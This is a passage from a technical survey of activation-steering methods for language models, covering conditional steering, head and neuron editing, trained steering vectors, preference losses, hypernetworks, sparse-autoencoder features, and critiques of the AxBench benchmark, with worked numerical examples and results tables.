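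The operator has to choose the layer for the check, the threshold and whether steering starts above or below it, in addition to the usual layer and strength for the behaviour vector. The paper reports that results are highly sensitive to these settings. Steering can fail because the check misclassifies the input, or because the behaviour vector doesn't reliably produce refusals even when the check is correct. An overall refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, so a useful test also measures how often the check triggers steering on each kind of input.

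### Editing selected components

Inference-time intervention (ITI), introduced in 2023, changes only the outputs of selected attention heads, whereas the methods so far change a whole activation. It trains a linear probe on each head, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts the outputs of those heads. The experimenter chooses how many heads to edit and how strongly.

Im and Li tested one part of ITI by steering the residual stream with a probe's weights. On corrigibility, the probe vector's direction was similar to that of difference-in-means, but the vector was much shorter and had less effect on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended answers, the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting the vector was larger than for difference-in-means on three of seven behaviours, including corrigibility (7.6 points compared with 2.3). They didn't select individual heads, so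 these results don't measure the full method.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that even a single head is too large a unit to steer. When a layer multiplies an activation by a weight matrix, each number in the activation scales one column of that matrix, and different columns favour different output tokens. They tested this on yes-or-no questions with Llama 2 7B Chat, which answered 70.5% correctly without steering. ITI reached 71.6%, and another method that edited all 128 numbers in one head reached 73.7%. Editing one of those numbers gave 74.5%, while editing some of the others lowered accuracy. This comparison favours the best single number because Feng and colleagues picked it from 32 candidates after seeing the results.

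Their method, AUSteer, chooses the numbers from contrastive pairs. For each position in the activations, it counts how often the value is higher on the positive side. If this happens in 90 of 100 pairs, the position scores 0.9. A position that is higher on the negative side in 90 pairs also scores 0.9, since it separates the classes equally well. AUSteer ranks all positions this way, keeps at most 100 and multiplies their values:

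x ← x(1 + αr) if x is usually higher in positive examples

x ← x(1 − αr) if it is usually lower

Here r is the position's score. The edit is proportional to x, so it adapts to each input, but it can also push in the wrong direction. Suppose a position has the value −0.2 in positive examples and −0.6 in negative ones. With α = 1 and r = 0.9, AUSteer changes −0.6 to −1.14, which is further from the positive value. The score also ignores the size of a difference, so a tiny gap that holds in every pair ranks above a large one that holds in most pairs.

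The next table lists what an experimenter has to supply and choose for each method.

| Method | Inputs | Free settings | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Positive and negative texts | Layer, token, strength | Absorbs other differences between the classes |
| PCA | Positive texts, or both classes | As above, plus centring and number of components | Follows the largest source of variation |
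| LAT | Texts from both classes | As above, plus the random pairing | Topic can dominate the differences |
| In-context vectors | Contrastive demonstrations | Number of demonstrations, strength | Depends on the demonstrations chosen |
| Angular steering | Positive and negative texts | Plane, target angle | Incoherent text in small models |
| Spherical steering | Positive and negative texts | Layer, rotation strength, gate | High perplexity at large angles |
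| CAST | Texts for the behaviour and the condition | Layers, strength, threshold, side of the threshold | Highly sensitive to its settings |
| ITI | Positive and negative texts | Number of heads, strength | An accurate probe may steer weakly |
| AUSteer | Contrastive pairs | Number of positions, strength | Can push negative values the wrong way |

### When a single direction works

Difference-in-means always returns a vector, even when the examples have no common direction. A simple check is to compare each pair's difference with the average difference. In the four-pair example, the cosine similarities with v are 0.89, 0.89, 0.95 and 0.71, for an average of 0.86. The differences (2, 7), (2, −7), (3, 6) and (1, −6) give the same steering vector, (2, 0), but it describes none of them well. Their mean cosine similarity with it is only 0.29.

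Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this directional agreement predicts how well steering works. They built CAA vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 training examples and 500 test questions per dataset. They measured success by how much steering changed the gap between the model's scores for the target answer and the other answer. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The same was true of datasets whose positive and negative activations were better separated along the vector.

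Steering backfired on about a third of all questions, lowering the relative score of the target answer. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. An average effect can hide these failures. If steering raises the score gap by 3 points on two-thirds of questions and lowers it by 3 on the rest, the average is a gain of 1.

However, higher agreement between training differences doesn't always mean better steering. Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included an explicit instruction or five worked examples. Braun's thesis shows that these additions made the differences agree much more. With instructions and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full data for most datasets. But no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. The instructions may have added the same difference to every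 pair, such as the contrast between being told to show a behaviour and being told to avoid it. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format than for choosing between formats.

The seven kinds of prompt also produced different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were correlated across datasets. This suggests that much of the unreliability comes from how the model represents a behaviour, and that rewriting the training prompts may not fix it. The evidence comes from one 2023 model and questions with two possible answers. Braun and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for other methods that add a fixed vector, but are unsure whether it holds for methods that make more flexible edits.

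The choice of behaviours therefore matters as much as the number of examples when comparing methods. A test made up of high-agreement behaviours favours difference-in-means, while methods that adapt their edit to the input have more opportunity to do better when agreement is low. Experimenters can compute agreement without generating text, so they can report it for every behaviour they test.

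## Interventions learned by gradient descent

Difference-in-means computes a direction from recorded activations, and the experimenter then tests whether adding it changes the text. Most learned interventions use the text as the training signal. Training usually repeats four steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt and an answer that shows the target behaviour, with the edit in place at the chosen layer.
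2. Compute a loss from the probabilities that the edited model gives to the answer's tokens.
3. Work backwards through the later layers to find how a small change to each number in the edit would change the loss.
4. Adjust those numbers slightly to lower the loss, and leave the model's weights as they are.

The third step supplies information that difference-in-means lacks. If a direction separates positive from negative examples but has no influence on the answer, changing the edit along that direction doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't favour it. But the experimenter needs complete answers to train on.

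### Why a good classifier can steer badly

Linear probes are an exception, because gradient descent trains them on labels instead of the model's output. A probe estimates the probability that an activation h comes from a positive example as

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. The weights w then serve as the steering vector.

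On AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that probes recognised concepts about as well as difference-in-means. Both scored 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But probes were worse at steering, scoring 0.098 out of 2 compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means.

A direction that classifies well may steer poorly because a classifier can use irrelevant information to cancel noise. Suppose the first number in an activation is refusal plus topic, and the second is topic alone. Three refusing texts have the activations (2, 0), (5, 3) and (−1, −3), and three other texts have (0, 0), (3, 3) and (−3, −3). The first number alone doesn't separate the classes. The direction w = (1, −1) separates them perfectly, since w·h is 2 for every refusing text and 0 for every other text, but adding it to an activation also changes the topic. The difference-in-means vector, (2, 0), classifies worse,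 but adding it changes only refusal.

A direction can also carry information that later layers don't use. A probe can detect the concept from it, but changing the direction has little effect on the generated text.

Other results suggest that the low AxBench score isn't only the fault of the direction. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered four models on 11 tasks, with an edit at every layer. At a fixed strength, probes trained with the loss above averaged 68% accuracy and mean differences 67%. The paper's own method, CLAS, keeps each direction fixed and trains a formula that computes the strength from the current activation:

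h ← h + (c·h + b)d

Here d is the fixed direction, and c and b are trained on ten prompts with answers. Training them raised the average for the same probe directions to 76% and the average for random directions from 29% to 62%, so trained strengths can produce much of the effect even when the direction is random.

Directions that steer well can also be poor concept detectors, so detection accuracy is a poor guide to how well a direction steers. Hsu and colleagues tested directions from ReFT, a family of trained activation edits, as concept detectors. Averaged over layers and models, these directions were 70% accurate, compared with 67% for random directions and 95% for the best kind of probe.

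### Training a vector on answers

The supervised steering vector is the simplest edit trained on output. It has the same form as a CAA vector, but gradient descent chooses v to minimise

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎, with h ← h + v)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token t of the desired answer and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before it. This is the standard language-modelling loss, which falls as the answer becomes more probable.

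This method came last in AxBench, with an average steering score of 0.026. Later papers got far better results from almost the same procedure. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the vector by a random strength at each training step. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) set the strength according to how clearly each training answer showed the target. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20.

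| Vector | Strength during training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, AxBench version | Always 1 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Trained, Heyman and Vandeputte | Set by the training answer | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Trained, Wu, Yu and colleagues | Drawn from ten values, 2 to 20 | 0.568 | 0.788 |
| Difference-in-means | No training | 0.178 | 0.322 |

A team would conclude that training is useless if it used the first recipe, but that training beats difference-in-means by a wide margin if it used either of the others.

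*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the fixed strength of 1. Activations can be very long vectors, so an edit at strength 1 must grow long before it has much effect. Wu, Yu and colleagues' trained vectors reached a length of about 20 to 30, and they chose strengths that would make the edit as long as a typical activation. Without random strengths, results also varied much more between training settings.

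Heyman and Vandeputte got a usable vector without drawing strengths at random, so other training choices probably matter too. The numbers also come from separate papers, each with its own tuning.

Bao and colleagues instead train the strength α together with the direction v. Their analysis of very wide networks implies that if one of the two learns faster, the other must learn proportionally more slowly. They got the best results by giving α a large starting value and a higher learning rate than v. On Gemma 2 9B, the vector scored 0.821 without a search for the right strength for each concept.

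### ReFT-r1 and LoReFT

ReFT-r1, introduced with AxBench, trains one direction w of length 1 to detect a concept and steer toward it. During training, each token gets a detection score:

aᵢ = max(0, w·hᵢ)

The method averages the k highest scores in the text and uses the result as the strength for every token. If four tokens score 6, 4, 1 and 0 and k is 2, the strength is (6 + 4)/2 = 5, and each activation becomes h + 5w. The loss is

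language-modelling loss + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

In the example, the second term is λ × 1. This term pushes w toward a direction that responds strongly to a few tokens and not at all to the rest, which makes w more useful as a detector. After training, the operator adds αw to every token, as with difference-in-means.

In AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored 0.938 for detection and 0.543 for steering, more than twice the steering score of difference-in-means. But the detection part may contribute little to steering. At layer 20, ReFT-r1's steering scores were 0.509 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.630 on Gemma 2 9B, almost the same as those of the vectors that Heyman and Vandeputte trained without the detection part (0.504 and 0.633).

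LoReFT uses the same language-modelling loss with a more flexible edit. It changes the activation only within a small subspace of r dimensions:

h ← h + (hW₁ + b − hW₂)W₂ᵀ

The term hW₂ gives the activation's current coordinates in the subspace, and hW₁ + b computes new ones. The edit replaces the old coordinates with the new ones and leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged.

For example, suppose the subspace is the first coordinate of a two-number activation, and training produces the rule "new value = half the second coordinate plus 4". The activation (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), while (7, 2) becomes (5, 2). The edit raises the first coordinate in one case and lowers it in the other, which adding a fixed vector can't do.

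This flexibility requires more trained parameters. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a rank-4 LoReFT edit has 32,772 parameters at each layer. In AxBench, LoReFT edited four layers and scored 0.741, the highest average of any trained method. LoReFT differs from ReFT-r1 in the form of the edit, the number of layers it edits and the tokens it changes (only those in the prompt), so the gap between their scores doesn't show which of these differences matters.

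### Training on preferences

The language-modelling loss raises the probability of answers that show the target behaviour but doesn't directly lower the probability of ordinary answers. Preference methods train on both, using one answer of each kind (y⁺ and y⁻, respectively) for each prompt.

Bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), a 2024 method, measures how far steering changes each answer's probability from its value in the unsteered model:

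Δ = log[p_steered(y⁺)/p(y⁺)] − log[p_steered(y⁻)/p(y⁻)]

loss = −log σ(αβΔ)

The constant β is usually small, such as 0.1. The strength α can be positive or negative during training. When it is negative, the method subtracts the vector and the other answer becomes the preferred one, so a single vector is trained to work in both directions.

Suppose the unsteered model gives y⁺ a log-probability of −60 and y⁻ one of −40, and steering changes these to −50 and −45. Then Δ = 10 + 5 = 15. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, steering lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the steered model still gives y⁻, the ordinary answer, a higher probability than y⁺.

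Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this comparison with the unsteered model makes BiPO too cautious for large changes, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two answers under steering:

Δ⁺ = β⁺ × (average log-probability per token of y⁺) − (average log-probability per token of y⁻)

The weight β⁺ is the log-probability of y⁻ minus that of y⁺ in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. If both answers in the example have 50 tokens, β⁺ is 20 and Δ⁺ = 20 × (−1) + 0.9 = −19.1. The loss, −log σ(Δ⁺), is about 19. At these probabilities, BiPO therefore makes only small further updates to the intervention, while RePS still makes large ones. Although RePS is called reference-free, it uses the unsteered model, but only to set this weight.

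RePS also treats the negative direction differently. Instead of subtracting the vector, it removes whatever part of the activation points along it:

h ← h − max(0, h·v)v/‖v‖²

With v = (1, 0), the removal changes (3, 4) to (0, 4) but leaves (−3, 4) unchanged. A second loss term trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer after this removal. Both terms use the same v, so training favours a direction whose presence adds the concept and whose absence suppresses it.

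Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors with all three losses on 72 answer pairs per concept. They searched the same number of training settings for each loss, 72 on Gemma 2 and 168 on Gemma 3. They left BiPO out of the Gemma 3 tests because it had done poorly on the smaller models.

| Model and layer | BiPO | Language modelling | RePS | Gain over language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 14% |
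| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 | 3% |

RePS clearly helped on Gemma 2. The gains on Gemma 3 are 0.011 and 0.041 points, and each comes from a single training run. When Wu, Yu and colleagues repeated runs with identical settings, the best scores differed by up to 0.05. That check probably used only a few concepts, so averages over 100 concepts should vary less. Still, the 12B gain in particular could be chance. Scores for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 aren't comparable, because the Gemma 3 tests used different training data and allowed longer answers.

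The BiPO scores may understate how well the method works. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained BiPO at a strength of 1 but used strengths from 2 to 20 for the other two losses on Gemma 2. Supervised vectors trained at a strength of 1 also did badly in AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues say they chose BiPO's strengths to optimise its performance, but the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the strengths.

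RePS also improved LoRA on all four models, but its effect on LoReFT was mixed. LoReFT scored slightly lower with RePS than with language modelling at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B (0.758 against 0.768) and clearly lower on Gemma 3 12B (0.651 against 0.714). On Gemma 3 12B, the plain RePS vector scored 1.230, higher than both of the more flexible edits, LoRA (0.950) and LoReFT. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a longer search for training settings might improve the flexible edits.

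For the same concept, RePS and language modelling produced vectors that pointed in similar directions. Their effects differed more when steering was too strong, with RePS vectors tending to produce coherent fragments and language-modelling vectors producing repeated words. RePS vectors were worse at detecting concepts, another case in which better steering came with worse classification.

### Imitating a prompt

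Prompt steering replacement (PSR) trains an edit to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations. To measure this effect, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model answer a question under an instruction, such as "be sycophantic". They then ran the model on the same answer without the instruction and subtracted the new activations from the original ones. The instruction strongly changed the activations of some tokens and barely changed those of others.

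PSR therefore computes a separate strength for each token:

h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

If α is 2 and w·h + b is −1, 0.5 and 3 for three tokens, the edit adds nothing to the first token's activation, v to the second's and 6v to the third's. Training can fit w, b and v by minimising either the squared difference between the edited activations and those the prompt produces, or the language-modelling loss on the prompted answers.

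The method has a single-layer version, S-PSR, and an all-layer version, A-PSR, which jointly trains a separate w, b and v for each layer. When S-PSR is trained by imitation, its training loss includes errors at the edited layer and all later ones. For personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte trained only on coherent answers in which the prompt had produced the trait, so an edit could in principle do better than the prompt it imitates.

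They also trained constant vectors in the same way, which separates the effect of varying the strength from the effect of editing more layers. In the next table, the interventions in the trait and AxBench columns were trained by imitation, and those in the format column were trained with the language-modelling loss. Trait scores are on a scale from 0 to 100 and are measured at a strength where the steered text is as coherent as prompted text.

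| Edit | Traits, Llama 3.1 8B | Output formats, Gemma 2 9B | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, one layer | 50.1 | 13.4% | 0.903 |
| S-PSR | 74.7 | 66.1% | 0.900 |
| Constant, all layers | 91.3 | 50.4% | 1.053 |
| A-PSR | 96.4 | 71.9% | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 95.7 | 85.7% | 1.075 |

Varying the strength made the largest difference for output formats, perhaps because a rule such as ending with a set phrase matters only at certain tokens. But the constant vectors in that test used an untuned strength of 1, which may have hurt their results. In the single-layer AxBench test, varying the strength made no difference. Wu, Yu and colleagues likewise found that learning a strength for each token barely improved their vectors. For traits, editing every layer mattered more than varying the strength.

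The better training signal depended on the model and the task. With S-PSR on AxBench, imitation beat language modelling on Gemma 2 9B (0.900 versus 0.667) but did worse on Gemma 2 2B (0.367 versus 0.618). Imitation also did worse on output formats. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that a single direction can't reproduce how some formatting instructions change the activations. The language-modelling loss is less restrictive because only the final text has to match.

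### Producing an edit from a description

All these methods train a new edit for every concept, whereas a hypernetwork is one network that produces edits for many. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) builds one from a copy of the steered model with its last layers removed. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "use C++ syntax" and outputs a steering vector. It is trained with the language-modelling loss while the steered model stays frozen.

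HyperSteer has three versions. The first receives only the description, so it gives the same vector for every prompt. The second also receives the user's prompt as text. The third receives the description and the steered model's activations on the prompt. Sun and colleagues trained all three on about 16,000 concepts, with 72 examples per concept, and tested them on 500 training concepts and 500 new ones.

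| Information besides the description | 2B, training concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, training concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| User's prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

On new concepts, the third version beat ReFT-r1, even though the ReFT-r1 vectors were trained specifically for those concepts. ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 on the 2B model and 0.630 on the 9B model. Part of the improvement comes from access to the prompt, since the first version, which had no such access, did worse than ReFT-r1 on the 2B model and about equally well on the 9B model.

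Flow-based activation steering (FLAS), from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, also starts from a description but moves the activation in several small steps. A trained network computes a velocity, meaning the direction and speed of movement, from the current activation h, the time t and the description c. With N steps over a total time T, each step is

h ← h + (T/N) · velocity(h, t, c)

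Suppose T = 3, N = 3 and the activation starts at (0, 0). If the velocities are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the activation moves to (1, 0), then (2, 1), then (2, 2). The path bends because the network computes a new velocity after each step. If the velocity were always v, the result would be h + Tv, which is ordinary steering with strength T.

Training uses the language-modelling loss on positive examples and draws T at random between 0.5 and 2, so that the operator can later adjust the steering strength through T. A penalty discourages similar velocities for different concepts. Without this penalty, the score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.932 on Gemma 2 2B.

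With T = 2 for every concept, FLAS scored 1.015 on new concepts on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model. The published prompting scores are 0.762 and 1.091. Jin and colleagues conclude that FLAS consistently beats prompting, but the 9B margin is only 0.022. AxBench's list of new concepts isn't public, so Jin and colleagues drew 100 of their own and took the baseline scores from papers that used different concepts. Their 95% confidence interval for the 2B score is about ±0.05. If the 9B score is similarly uncertain, its lead over prompting could come from the choice of concepts.

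Jin and colleagues also argue that effective steering requires curved, multi-step paths. On the 2B model, one step scored 0.837, two scored 0.970 and three scored 1.015, while ten gave no significant further gain. Using several steps helps FLAS, but each step runs the trained network again, so the extra computation may explain some of the gain. Even the one-step version scored well above HyperSteer's 0.608, though the two were tested on different concepts.

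### Counting examples when concepts share training

HyperSteer and FLAS use no examples of a new concept, but training on 16,000 concepts with 72 examples each takes about 1.15 million examples. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on 9, 500, 1,900, 5,500 and 16,000 concepts, and its score on the same new concepts rose with each increase, passing the prompting baseline somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. HyperSteer's score on new concepts also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts.

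Whether a hypernetwork needs more data than per-concept methods depends on how many concepts the operator wants to steer. For a single concept, difference-in-means needs a few dozen texts, while training a hypernetwork from scratch needs the whole training collection. Training separate vectors for all 16,000 concepts, with 72 examples each, would use as many examples as the hypernetwork.

Jin and colleagues withheld 500 concepts at random from a list of automatically generated SAE feature labels. Some of the withheld concepts may closely resemble ones used in training, so withholding whole groups of related concepts would be a stricter test.

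Pretraining also provides information that a count of steering examples doesn't include. In a small test on the 2B model, HyperSteer scored 0.733 on training concepts when initialized with the language model's weights and 0.601 when initialized randomly. The pretrained network may represent much of a description's meaning before it is trained on any steering data.

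## Sparse autoencoder features and the AxBench benchmark

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides thousands of directions without labelled text, whereas hypernetworks need labelled examples of many concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used an SAE to steer Claude 3 Sonnet toward talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. The AxBench results of early 2025 made SAEs look much less useful for steering, but researchers still disagree about whether the benchmark tested them fairly.

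### From an activation to features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

In the SAEs that AxBench tests, σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, so only a few features are active for any one token. Each row of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction. The approximation x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature value, plus the fixed vector b_dec. Training minimises

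‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

This loss doesn't depend on the text the language model then writes. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) points out that features trained for reconstruction aren't necessarily useful for steering.

The features also have no names, so researchers usually label them by having a language model describe what the texts that activate a feature have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

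### Adding a direction or clamping a value

To steer with feature f, an experimenter can add its decoder direction d_f to every activation, just like any other steering vector. The alternative is clamping, which sets the feature's value to a constant c, runs the decoder and adds back the reconstruction error x − x̂. The other features cancel out, which leaves

x ← x + (c − z_f)d_f

Clamping therefore also adds a vector, but the size of that vector depends on how active the feature already is. Suppose d_f = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. A token with z_f = 0 receives (6, 8), a token with z_f = 5 receives (3, 4), and a token with z_f = 15 receives (−3, −4). Adding 10d_f instead would give all three tokens (6, 8).

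Wu and colleagues tested both methods on AxBench, where adding scored an average of 0.165 out of 2 and clamping scored 0.088. The gap was small at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B (0.140 against 0.120). They also found that clamping to very small values affected the text much as clamping to large ones did, which they call odd but don't explain.

### How AxBench works

AxBench tests methods at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each of these four layers, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels. A typical label is "error messages related to system calls and file operations".

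Each concept has 144 training examples, half positive and half negative. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes each positive example by answering an instruction while working the concept into its answer. The negative examples are ordinary answers from the Gemma model that the experimenters plan to steer, and all concepts share them. Because different models write the two halves, a method that uses the labels could partly learn the difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's. In the later SteerScope data, one model writes both answers to the same instruction, which avoids this problem.

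The detection test measures how well a method recognises the concept in about 72 new texts. Some are hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might discuss a savings bank. The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen negative one.

In the steering test, the model answers ten instructions per concept, at 14 strengths for each adjustable method. The benchmark uses five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to evaluate it. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

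### The ranking

The next table gives average detection scores and all the steering scores. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method outscored the SAE, counting each tie as half a win.

| Method | Detection | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average steering | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
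| LoReFT | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
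| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised vector | 0.912 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

The full fine-tuning results cover only 20 concepts on the 2B model. Prompting's overall lead comes mainly from the 9B model, because LoReFT matches it on the 2B model.

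The SAE steered better than four of the labelled methods, although the paper's subtitle is "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". It lost most clearly to prompting, fine-tuning, LoReFT and ReFT-r1. Difference-in-means beat it by less, scoring higher on 58.7% of concepts, and that lead nearly disappeared in the later layer of each model.

The detection scores warrant some caution. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, almost as high as the best methods, so many of the concepts are probably easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. Two gradient-based detection methods did worse than chance, scoring 0.426 and 0.246.

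### Was the comparison fair to SAEs?

The labelled methods used more information about each concept than the SAEs did. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 learned from 144 examples of each concept they were tested on, while the SAEs relied on an automatic label to link a feature to the concept. For the 2B model, AxBench also used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma, because none existed for the instruction-tuned version that it steers.

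But the choice of concepts favoured the SAE, since every concept came from the label of an SAE feature. A user who wants to steer towards a different concept may find no matching feature.

SAE-A gives SAEs the same labelled data. For each concept, it picks the feature whose highest activation in each text best separates the two halves of the training set. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the average steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. Labels therefore did not close the steering gap, at least when they were used only to find a good detector.

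The feature labels were another weakness. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts to fit each label, so a correctly labelled feature should detect them well. The score of 0.695 suggests that many labels were wrong or too vague. SAE-A's higher score shows that the same SAE often contained a better detector. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

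SAEs could still be worth using if they covered many more concepts than labelled methods can. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions for 16,000 concepts. They estimated that generating the data cost about $0.008 per concept, or roughly $130 in total. The labelled approach requires someone to list the concepts in advance, whereas an SAE can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

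### Selecting features by their effect on output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench tested steering with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. Automatic labels describe what activates a feature, so they can make an input feature look suitable for steering.

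Their output score takes four steps.

1. Multiply the feature's decoder direction by the model's final matrix, which converts vectors into token scores, and list the 20 tokens the direction favours most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
3. Run it again with the feature strongly amplified.
4. Take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in each run and compute (1 − rank/vocabulary size) × probability. The output score is the increase from the first run to the second.

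If amplifying the feature makes one of these tokens the most probable next word, with a probability of 0.8, the score is close to 0.8. The calculation needs no labelled examples and took about six seconds per feature.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma responded to the word "primary" and had an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. A feature for hair in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced "She saw a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". Output features were mostly in the last third of the layers, and few features scored highly as both input and output features.

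Arad and colleagues removed features with output scores below 0.01, which made up about 60% of a random sample. Text steered with the remaining features contained more of the target words. This result is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both count the same 20 tokens. Their rerun of AxBench on Gemma 2 9B is a better test, because a judge rates the text against the feature's label.

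| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that good feature selection makes SAEs two to three times better at steering and competitive with labelled methods. However, much of the improvement came from rerunning the test with every feature included, before any selection. This rerun accounts for about three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31 and a little under a third of the rise at layer 20.

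The rerun used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. It also combined the ratings in an order that gives higher scores. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages across answers, while Arad and colleagues average each rating across answers first and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction without the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers 0, for an average of 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. The rival methods kept their original AxBench scores, so their scores and those of the filtered SAEs aren't directly comparable.

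The filter also changes the set of concepts. When a concept's labelled feature fails, the filter drops the concept from the SAE average instead of substituting a better feature, while the average for ReFT-r1 includes its failures. The rerun is good evidence that the output score predicts which features will steer well, but not that an SAE can steer toward an arbitrary concept as well as ReFT-r1 can. The score may also miss useful features for abstract qualities such as sarcasm, because these qualities needn't favour any particular word.

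### Relabelling features with human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the SAEs but replaced the automatic labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of feature and tag, they checked whether the feature was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag, and heavily penalised activity in other posts. They dropped rare tags and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches.

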